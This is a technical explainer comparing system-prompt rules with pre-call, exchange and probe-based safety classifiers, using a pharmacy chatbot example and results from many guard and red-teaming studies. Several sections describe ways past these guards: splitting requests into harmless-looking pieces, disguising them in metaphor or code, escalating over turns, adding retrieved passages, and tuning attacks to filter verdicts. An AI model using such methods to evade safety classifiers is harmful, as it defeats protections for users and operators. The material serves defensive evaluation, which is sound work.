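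With suitable prompts, the first model refused toxic requests at a rate within 5% of RealSafe's. It wrongly refused about half as many of the hardest harmless requests as RealSafe did, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the ordinary ones. Neither principles nor rules consistently worked better.

One model was based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama, so they differed in more than safety training. RealSafe was also easy to beat on false refusals, because it refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests. Each of the three runs used 400 such requests, harmful and harmless together, and the results varied too much between runs for finer comparisons. The experiment shows that prompting can balance refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than one overcautious form of training.

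Training can improve or worsen a model's judgement more than a prompt does. Barmina and colleagues provide a comparison within one model, because they also trained Qwen 3.5 27B on their supportive refusals. The trained version complied with none of 403 harmful requests from one benchmark. On the matched safe and unsafe requests, however, it refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones, compared with 59.0% for the original. False refusals also fell, from 13.2% to 3.6%, but d', calculated from both rates, fell from about 1.3 to 0.8. The training examples covered only five subjects, and the model did not reliably apply the new behaviour to others.

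### More than yes or no

All of these measurements record only whether a reply is a refusal, which leaves out much of what an operator wants from a system prompt. The *PsychoSafe* prompt, for example, changed the content of refusals more than their number. On 500 sensitive requests, the refusal rate rose from 90.6% to 96.0%, while the share of replies that referred the user to outside help rose from 64.8% to 95.2%. The average relevance rating also rose from 3.90 to 4.52 out of 5.

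Another model gave these ratings, and its agreement with two human raters was only moderate to substantial. Some of the criteria also matched what the prompt asked for, so the gains show that the model followed its instructions, but not that people in crisis were better off.

A system prompt can also encourage a model to ask a question before it decides. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask users to clarify them. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that prioritised clarification raised the share of replies asking for it from 32.3% to 47.4%. The 32.3% was already high, probably in part because many of the other prompts also mentioned asking. About three-quarters of the test items in this analysis concerned conflicting instructions, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary customer questions.

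Prompts that prioritised partial help, such as a safe alternative to a harmful request, raised the share of such replies from 2.8% to 6.8%. This result is less certain because the automatic judge often mislabelled them. In a sample of 105 replies, a human rater found 27 that gave safe help, but the judge had labelled only five of those the same way.

A pharmacy customer who asks the chatbot whether she can take "two of the white ones" has not said which medicine she means. With a well-written system prompt, the chatbot can ask her, tell her where the leaflet lists the maximum dose and give her the pharmacist's number, all in the polite tone the pharmacy wants. A classifier that sends a preset refusal cannot do this. Measuring how much the prompt and the classifier each add requires tests that vary both.

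## How a classifier refuses a request before the model answers

An operator who uses a pre-call classifier must choose what text to give it, what score threshold to set, and what to do with requests that cross the threshold. These choices affect which requests the classifier misses and which it wrongly blocks.

### From a message to an action

Checking only the customer's latest message is simplest, but the classifier can then miss what the message means in context. "And for a child?" looks harmless on its own but is a dosing question if the previous message was about ibuprofen. Giving the classifier the whole conversation solves this problem but can cause repeated blocks, because a request that triggered the classifier once stays in the history. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users about this and suggests editing the earlier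 message.

Input length is another constraint. Astroware AI trained the input classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) on texts of up to 1,200 tokens. It proposes splitting longer inputs into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that start 2,048 tokens apart, an input of 10,000 tokens takes four passes. The windows cover all the text, but each extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window had an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, a harmless input with four windows would have a 16% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.957⁴). The real figure should be lower because the windows share text.

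HaloGuard returns a verdict, a category such as fraud or self-harm, and a confidence for that category. Each category has its own threshold, so a developer can block suspected weapons requests at low confidence and require higher confidence for subjects that people often ask about for legitimate reasons. Developers can also set a threshold to produce the number of refusals they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's own classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of the classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

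With one threshold, the code can either allow or block a request, and a second threshold adds a third action for scores in between. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a policy from the vendor TypeSafe AI that sends a request for review at a score of 0.35 and blocks it at 0.70. Under that policy, a pharmacy question that scored 0.5 would go to a member of staff. Human review suits borderline cases, but the customer has to wait and somebody has to be on duty. The code could also send a preset refusal, pass the request to a larger classifier, or have a less capable model answer it.

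### Why a refused request never meets the persona

When the classifier triggers a preset refusal, the chatbot model does not process the request. The message therefore produces no activations that could move along the Assistant Axis, and the model does not have to resolve a conflict between the operator's rule and the customer's. Even if a customer has spent an hour getting the pharmacy chatbot to act like an old friend, the customer receives the preset refusal instead of a reply in that persona. If the classifier reads only the latest message, its decision is the same whether or not the chatbot has drifted.

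Many classifiers are themselves language models, so an hour of friendly talk may change the score given by one that reads the whole conversation. Such a classifier still has a narrower task than the chatbot, which is to produce a label, and it doesn't have to stay consistent with the character in the chat.

The separation also depends on what the software does after the classifier refuses a request. If the refused message stays in the conversation history, the chatbot will read it when the customer writes again. An operator can prevent this by deleting the message. Sending the request to a weaker model gives up some of the separation, because that model reads the request and its response depends on its own persona and refusal training.

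### Checks that need the model to run

An exchange classifier needs at least part of the model's reply before it can judge an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues' version first scores the user's prompt alone, much as a pre-call classifier would. It then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, and can stop the reply partway through.

A probe needs the chatbot model's activations, so the model has to start processing the request before the probe can work. The probe may react before the model has written anything, in which case the user sees the same thing as after a pre-call refusal. But the pharmacy rents its model, so it can't build a probe, though it can put its own classifier before or after the model.

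Anthropic moved towards these methods after testers found two weaknesses in its older system, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so a classifier reading only the answer didn't flag it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier.

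### Training a guard on near misses

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, classifies a request before the model is called and reads only the user's input. It comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its developers began with a "constitution" of 46 policy files, 29 describing harmful subjects and 17 describing harmless ones, which they divided into 2,940 subcategories. Language models then wrote most of the training examples from these descriptions.

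The main difficulty is that harmful and harmless requests share vocabulary. Someone planning arson and a fire investigator may both ask about accelerants. A classifier trained mostly on harmful examples can learn to react to the word, so the developers wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, on the same topic but with a different purpose. They also put role-play and unusual formatting around both kinds of example so the classifier wouldn't treat the format as a sign of harm.

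Of the 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary requests. The ordinary requests are included to prevent a separate error, in which a classifier trained on too much dangerous material flags everyday questions as harmful.

Across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. The best of eight other open guard models, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which is 15 times the size of the smaller HaloGuard, averaged 75.9, with 98.0 on one benchmark and 51.3 on another.

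HaloGuard's largest advantages came on ToxicChat and WildGuard, and its training examples borrowed phrasing from the training sets of both benchmarks. The developers kept the test questions out, but familiarity with the benchmarks' style may still have helped. The report also gives conflicting error rates for the 4-billion-parameter model. One table has it wrongly flagging 4.7% of harmless prompts and missing 7.7% of harmful ones, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%, so it is unclear which error the extra size reduced.

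The developers argue that most of the misses were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 errors and judged that 77% of the missed prompts labelled harmful were harmless, such as a request for a joke about men. Relabelling these prompts lowers the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the labels look wrong, but the reviewers applied HaloGuard's own constitution and checked only prompts where the model disagreed with the benchmark. Where the model agreed with a wrong label, its answer still counts as correct.

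Only 3% of the reviewed false alarms were labelling mistakes, so the false positive rate is more trustworthy. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 16.2% of harmless prompts in a mostly European group of languages, but 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian and Nepali ones. A pharmacy with many Hindi-speaking customers could not use the model at the threshold used in that test.

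One of HaloGuard's policies on harmful content covers regulated professional advice, which may overlap with the pharmacy's ban on dosing advice. But that policy would not include the pharmacy's distinction that its chatbot may explain a leaflet but not calculate a dose. To enforce that distinction, the pharmacy would have to train a classifier on its own rule or use one that accepts written rules.

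### A general model that judges scope

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach for Uber's customer-facing AI agents. A general-purpose model, Qwen 3 30B, receives a written description of what an agent is for and answers with one token that means allow or block. It acts as a pre-call classifier when it checks the user's request before the agent runs, and it also checks the agent's reply afterwards.

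The description includes a list of permitted requests, which another model drafts from the agent's code, tools and system prompt. The pharmacy's list might include opening hours, prescription status and questions about what a leaflet says. The guard then runs in "shadow mode", judging real requests without blocking any, so developers can add legitimate requests they had forgotten.

Pal and colleagues compared several versions of the description on a benchmark of messages to and from four agents, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The hardest off-topic requests were ones that would be valid for a different agent, such as a flight booking sent to the banking agent. In the table, "forbidden" includes both off-topic messages and attacks.

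| Description given to the guard | Off-topic messages blocked | Forbidden messages allowed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Revised list of permitted requests | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests only | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Revised permitted list and forbidden list | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

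A list of forbidden requests worked badly alone because nobody can list everything that a bank's chatbot is not for. Stating what the chatbot is for made the guard better at telling forbidden requests from allowed ones. The rates imply a d' of about 2.5 with the general description and 3.5 with the revised list. Adding the forbidden list left d' at about 3.5 and lowered the criterion c from 0.06 to −0.33, so the guard refused more readily but was no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

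The researchers revised the permitted list after studying the guard's errors on this benchmark, so the improvement from 9.9% to 4.7% may be partly due to fitting the list to the benchmark. They also report a check on held-out messages.

When a message combined a valid request with an out-of-scope one, the guard blocked the whole message 92.2% of the time. A pharmacy customer who asked for the opening hours and a job application letter would probably get neither, whereas a chatbot following a system prompt could give the opening hours and decline to write the letter.

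Uber chose its model partly for speed. A related model, Qwen 3 VL 30B, let through 7% of the attacks in an internal test, compared with 15% for the chosen model, but it took 150 milliseconds instead of 95. The chosen model also approved slightly more legitimate requests. Uber later improved the serving system and cut the median time per check to about 19 to 25 milliseconds. The system can reuse earlier computation because most of the input is the same policy text every time.

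Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. The system separately rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit. If those rejections reach users as refusals, the length limit blocks more requests than the guard blocks by mistake.

### A cheap check followed by a better one

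Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse any requests. But it must flag nearly all the harmful exchanges, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

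In the final version, the first stage is a probe. At each token, it multiplies the model's activations a by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant b:

z = w · a + b

A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. In training, the researchers averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe. Calculating z takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

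Training such a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose that two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position t by its averaged score z̄:

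weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ) / sum of exp(z̄) over all positions

If an exchange had two positions with scores of −2 and 3, they would get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. Training would therefore concentrate on the second, which the probe already scores as likely harmful, and the harmless opening would have little effect. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

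When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4, the combined score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 33%. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

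Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would require about 1% more computation.

That summary also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. Since harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

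### How strong the red-teaming record is

Anthropic paid people to attack each version of the system, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers looked for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

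| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in compute are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

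Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. No one in the paid programme found such a method for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers had also made only about a third as many attempts on the final system as on the cascade.

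Anthropic reports that the final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, 87% less than the 0.38% flagged by the original classifiers. The newer implementation of the old design flagged 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was added. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

### One million requests

Even a small false positive rate can produce more wrongful refusals than correct ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of those, or 950. If it also blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it wrongly refuses 999.

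| False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 950 | about 4,000 | 19% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

These rates are close to those of Anthropic's first and latest systems. The 95% comes from the first system, which blocked that share of the attacks that got past Claude's own training. With a false positive rate of 4.3%, HaloGuard's average on benchmarks, the classifier would block about 43,000 harmless requests, and only 2% of the requests it blocked would be harmful. Benchmarks contain many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

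The pharmacy is in an easier position because its forbidden requests are more common. If it gets 100 requests for a dose and 5,000 harmless questions a day, a classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones would block 95 requests correctly and 20 wrongly, so about four out of five refusals would be right.

Long conversations give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If errors were independent, a customer who sent 20 harmless messages would have a 7.7% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at an error rate of 0.4% per message, and a 1% chance at 0.05%. Real errors probably cluster around certain topics, so a customer asking about poisons would run a higher risk than one asking about opening hours.

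### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback model

An operator can limit the effect of these errors by having another model answer blocked requests. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. Anthropic lists three subjects that trigger this fallback: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the other two kinds. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

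Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. Opus 5 can still answer a student's question about viruses, but according to Anthropic it would give less help than the stronger model to somebody making a weapon. Fallback would not help with the pharmacy's dosing rule, because a weaker model can also state a dose and is more likely to get it wrong.

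The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so text that the user did not write can trigger a block. A block can come before the reply or interrupt it. Anthropic's own apps then rerun the request on Opus, notify the user of the switch and stay with Opus for the rest of the conversation. Operators who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a block returns a stop reason and no substitute answer.

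At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

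In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to Opus 5. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. The 85% figure isn't enough to confirm this, because a more permissive threshold would also reduce fallbacks. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Detection rates for that content before and after the change would show whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

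The cybersecurity classifiers have a safety margin too, larger than in previous models. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It aims to block the two most dangerous groups. It doesn't consider the third group, which includes scanning public systems, highly concerning, but it also blocks a large fraction of those requests.

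The help page now also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but it gives no error rates for any of them. It tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which do not include cybersecurity.

### What guards miss

A guard that reads one message at a time can miss an intention that becomes clear only over several messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists this as a limitation, and Pal and colleagues did not test attacks over several turns. Even the sliding windows can fail if the parts of a request are too far apart to fit in one window.

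Guards catch some gradual attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters, most of them older, against an automated attack that escalates over a conversation. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, 4% of the attempts passed both the input and output checks of Llama Guard, compared with 23% for OpenAI's moderation service and 48% for a filter called InjecGuard. The paper attributes the detections to the final harmful output remaining recognisable, but in its results Llama Guard flagged 95% of attempts at the input and only 11% at the output. The output figure is low partly because most of the attacks never obtained a harmful answer.

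A second weakness is that a user can hide a request in a metaphor, code or other unusual form that the chatbot can interpret but the classifier cannot. The disguise often makes the answer worse as well. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This difference is worrying because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

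Harmless text can also change a classifier's verdict. Many chatbots look up documents related to a question and add them to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect by adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. On average, five guard models changed their input verdicts in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the requests, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, so it missed a net of roughly 19 more harmful requests per 100.

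Adding just one passage produced most of the effect, so length was probably not the main cause. Asking the models to reason more, or warning them about the added text, helped only slightly. The pharmacy could avoid much of the problem by checking the customer's question before its software adds any leaflets. It would still need a separate check for harmful instructions hidden in a document.

A persistent attacker can also learn from the filter. Xin and colleagues ran an automated attack on a small open model protected by OpenAI's moderation service. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time without a filter, 28.4% when it ignored the filter, and 88.3% when it used the filter's verdicts to revise its attempts. The researchers conclude that filters make attacks meaningfully harder, which is true in this test, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. An operator can make such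 learning harder by limiting repeated attempts, which a classifier that judges each message separately will not do.

### Harmless requests in sensitive fields

Xin and colleagues also tested the filters on requests with no jailbreak. They paired 417 harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
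| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3 | 99% | 14% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard flagged every prompt in this test, including the harmless ones, which explains why it stopped nearly every jailbreak in the study's main experiment. The general reasoning model o3 caught 3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Llama Guard but flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. The table's false alarm rates for some filters differ from those implied by a chart in the same paper, which puts Llama Guard's at 10%, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

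The wrongly flagged prompts included requests for a poem about the Holocaust and a history of bomb technology. The filters seem to react partly to alarming words, even though all are more sophisticated than a keyword list. HaloGuard's paired examples are meant to reduce this error.

Newer models still flag some harmless requests. In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave 100 harmless requests, written to resemble harmful ones, to a specialised judge called Jev and five general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra. Jev flagged 27%, and the others flagged between 9% and 17%. These figures include requests that the policy would either block or send for review. Jev took 0.7 seconds per decision, while the general-purpose models took 4 to 24 seconds.

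Neither test predicts how many customers the pharmacy would turn away, because most of its customers ask about parcels, prescriptions and opening hours. The classifier is more likely to wrongly refuse customers who ask about overdoses, drug interactions or a child who has swallowed tablets, and they may be the ones who most need a quick answer. The pharmacy should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for these questions and include the pharmacist's number and an emergency line in its preset refusal.

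## System prompt rules and classifier refusal compared

The pharmacy can write its dosing rule into the system prompt, put a classifier in front of the chatbot, or do both. To measure what each defence contributes, researchers must test the same model with neither, with each alone, and with both. Few have done this, and the closest studies all differ from the pharmacy's case in some way.

### Forty-eight versions of one chatbot

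In December 2025, Abdulkadir varied both defences on Mistral 7B. The system prompts used four short safety instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against writing malware, in all 16 combinations. Each combination ran without a filter and with a filter at each of two thresholds, for 48 versions in total. Every version received 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests. The filter is an exchange classifier, and the code replaces the reply with a refusal if the score reaches the threshold.

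The table shows six of the versions. The times are averages over the three sets of prompts.

| Safety instructions | Filter threshold | Malware attack success | Jailbreak success | Harmless exchanges flagged | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filter | 48% | 98% | 42% | 8.6 |
| All four | No filter | 50% | 96% | 32% | 7.8 |
| None | 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% | 8.7 |
| None | 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% | 8.6 |
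| All four | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% | 7.7 |
| All four | 0.8 | 44% | 94% | 24% | 7.9 |

The instructions hardly affected attack success. Across all 16 combinations without a filter, the malware rate averaged 50%, compared with 48% with no instructions. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter lowered the average across the combinations to 43.5% and added about a tenth of a second per reply. Each set has 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points and the smaller differences are not meaningful. For example, without instructions, the 0.8 threshold appears to stop more malware than 0.5, although a higher threshold blocks fewer replies.

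One classifier both filtered the replies and judged the results, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. At the 0.5 threshold, the code had already substituted a refusal for the reply in every exchange that scored 0.5 or more, yet the classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreaks as successes. The paper does not state what score counted as a success. Unless that score was much lower than 0.5, the classifier was probably flagging refusals because the requests beside them looked alarming.

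The column for harmless requests is also misleading. It shows errors falling from 42% to 22% with filtering, but a filter cannot make a chatbot answer more harmless questions. The filter replaced flagged replies with refusals, which the classifier flags less often, so a wrongly refused question could count as an improvement. If the judge also used 0.5, the filter on its own would have refused roughly 42% of the harmless requests. The study therefore cannot show which defence works better, though it suggests that a few general safety instructions did little for this model.

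### The same attacks against a prompt and a guard

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* offers a better comparison, because separate graders judged the replies and the researchers counted actual refusals of harmless requests. They tested seven defences on Vicuna 7B, an older model with weak safety training. These included a system prompt that primes the model to refuse and an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks both the request and the reply.

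| Test | No defence | System prompt | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: plain harmful requests | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Attack success: one fixed string added to each request | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| Attack success: automated search over set sentences | 74% | 75% | 3% |
| Attack success: a model that rewrites its own requests | 22% | 7% | 19% |
| Refusals: harmless requests matched to the harmful ones | 8% | 39% | 26% |
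| Refusals: a separate set of harmless but sensitive requests | 16% | 86% | 35% |

On the first three attacks, the guard stopped more attempts than the system prompt did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The automated search, which could adapt to each defence, made the system prompt useless.

The result reversed when the attacker was a language model that read the replies and reworded its requests. It got past the guard 19% of the time and past the system prompt only 7% of the time, using about a thirtieth as many attempts as the other search. According to the paper, this attacker reworded requests so that the guard classified them as harmless. The system prompt may have blocked more attacks partly because it made Vicuna refuse almost anything sensitive, as the 86% in the last row indicates, which would leave the chatbot hardly usable for an operator.

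The researchers repeated the automated search on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time with no defence, 5% with the system prompt and 1% with the guard. But Llama 2 refused half of the matched harmless requests before anyone added a defence, so it was hard to compare how many extra refusals each defence caused.

### An input classifier combined with ranked instructions

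Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, come closest to the pharmacy's choice. They built a customer support chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, and tested it with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The first layer screens input before the model is called, using a list of known attack patterns and a small classifier. The second works mainly through the prompt, which labels each part of the input as coming from the operator, a document or the user, and tells the model to refuse instructions that conflict with a higher-ranking source. The third checks the reply.

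They tested every combination of the three layers. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Ranked instructions | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Both | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Output check alone | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Input screening stopped more attacks than the ranked instructions but blocked about four times as many harmless queries. Combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. Of the attacks that succeeded without either defense, 62% still succeeded with input screening and 73% with the ranked instructions. If the two defenses failed independently, using both would leave 45% of the original 71.4% success rate, or 32.1%, which is almost exactly the measured 31.5%. The defenses partly cover different attacks, since 100 of the 284 test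 attacks were in retrieved documents, which input screening does not check. The layer with the ranked instructions also includes a scanner that removes suspicious documents, so its effect is not due to the prompt alone.

Some of the numbers are hard to believe. The full system blocked fewer harmless queries than input screening alone, although input screening runs first and no later layer can undo a block. Ahmed and colleagues say the second layer reduces the number of attacks reaching the output check, but this doesn't explain the result because the harmless queries contain no attacks. Their sources add up to 2,240 attacks, while their dataset table lists 2,840. They also paraphrased each attack twice before dividing the data, so unless they kept all versions of an attack in the same split, the classifier trained on rewordings of attacks in the test set, which would inflate its results in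 particular.

### One policy, two places to put it

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a written policy in the prompt with the same policy in a separate guard. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, called software tools under local rules, such as a limit of $500 per transfer. Like the pharmacy's ban on dosing advice, this is a rule that general safety training could not have taught. The table gives results for the larger of two test sets.

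| Set-up | Violations carried out | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate guard: GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Separate guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Separate guard: Qwen 3 14B, trained for the task | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Putting the policy in the prompt had a very large effect, far larger than that of the safety instructions in the Mistral study. The trained guard did even better on both counts, so it was judging requests more accurately, not just refusing more often. But using a separate model does not always improve results. When GPT-6-luna was given the policy and used as a guard, it did worse on both counts than the agent with the policy in its own prompt.

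These guards check the tool call that the agent proposes, so the agent has to run first. Shang and colleagues tested them only on calls from an agent that had not seen the policy, although most operators would probably give the agent the policy and use a guard as well.

### A guarded model against an unguarded one

Anthropic reported a much larger effect from its first Constitutional Classifiers, the predecessors of the probe-based system that now protects some Claude models. They cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a public contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

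The 86% is the rate for Claude with safety training but no classifiers. The result shows how much protection the classifiers added beyond that training, but not whether they would work better than a rule in the system prompt, which might have stopped some of the same attacks. Anthropic screened inputs and outputs, so the figures don't show how many attacks the input check would have stopped by itself.

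Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured classifier refusal separately, though on a very different system. They put Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes, in front of a small Qwen model and blocked any prompt that scored 0.5 or more. The share of 720 harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts, chosen because they sound unsafe, rose from 1.2% to 10.8%.

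Adding a classifier would help a well-trained chatbot less than it helps a model that answers 73.2% of harmful prompts, because the chatbot would give fewer harmful answers to block. The 73.2% figure is also somewhat too high, since six of the 40 answers that one of the researchers read were safe.

In another version, Jev blocked only prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, Jev checked the chatbot's reply instead. In this version, the chatbot answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. Discriminability, calculated from these rates, is nearly the same in both versions (3.2 and 3.3), so the second is mostly a more permissive setting. But it also allows answers to some questions that need one, such as "What is suicide?" Jev gave that question a score of 0.59, enough for the simple gate to block it, but gave the chatbot's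 reply only 0.03.

### Failure by failure

The two defences work on different problems, which an overall attack success rate does not show. The table compares them on five failures the pharmacy might face. It also covers a check on the reply, since several of the systems above include one.

| Failure | System prompt rule | Pre-call classifier | Check on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | Adds little if training already covers it | Usually blocks it, along with some harmless requests on the same subject | Can stop an answer that gets through |
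| Harm spread over several turns | Stays in the input but may lose influence | Misses it if it reads only the latest message | Can recognise the final answer if the harm is visible there |
| Out-of-scope request | Works well in some models and badly in others; can still answer the permitted part | Works well with a list of permitted requests; tends to block mixed requests whole | Can stop an off-topic answer |
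| Rude or altered persona | The main defence, though it fades | Cannot detect it; can only block some messages that invite it | Can judge tone and character |
| Harmful reply to an innocent message | May make it less likely | Cannot detect it | Can stop it if the harm is recognisable |

The first row has the best evidence. The row on harm spread over several turns relies on separate evidence about how system prompt rules lose their effect and what classifiers miss, because none of the studies that vary both defences used long conversations.

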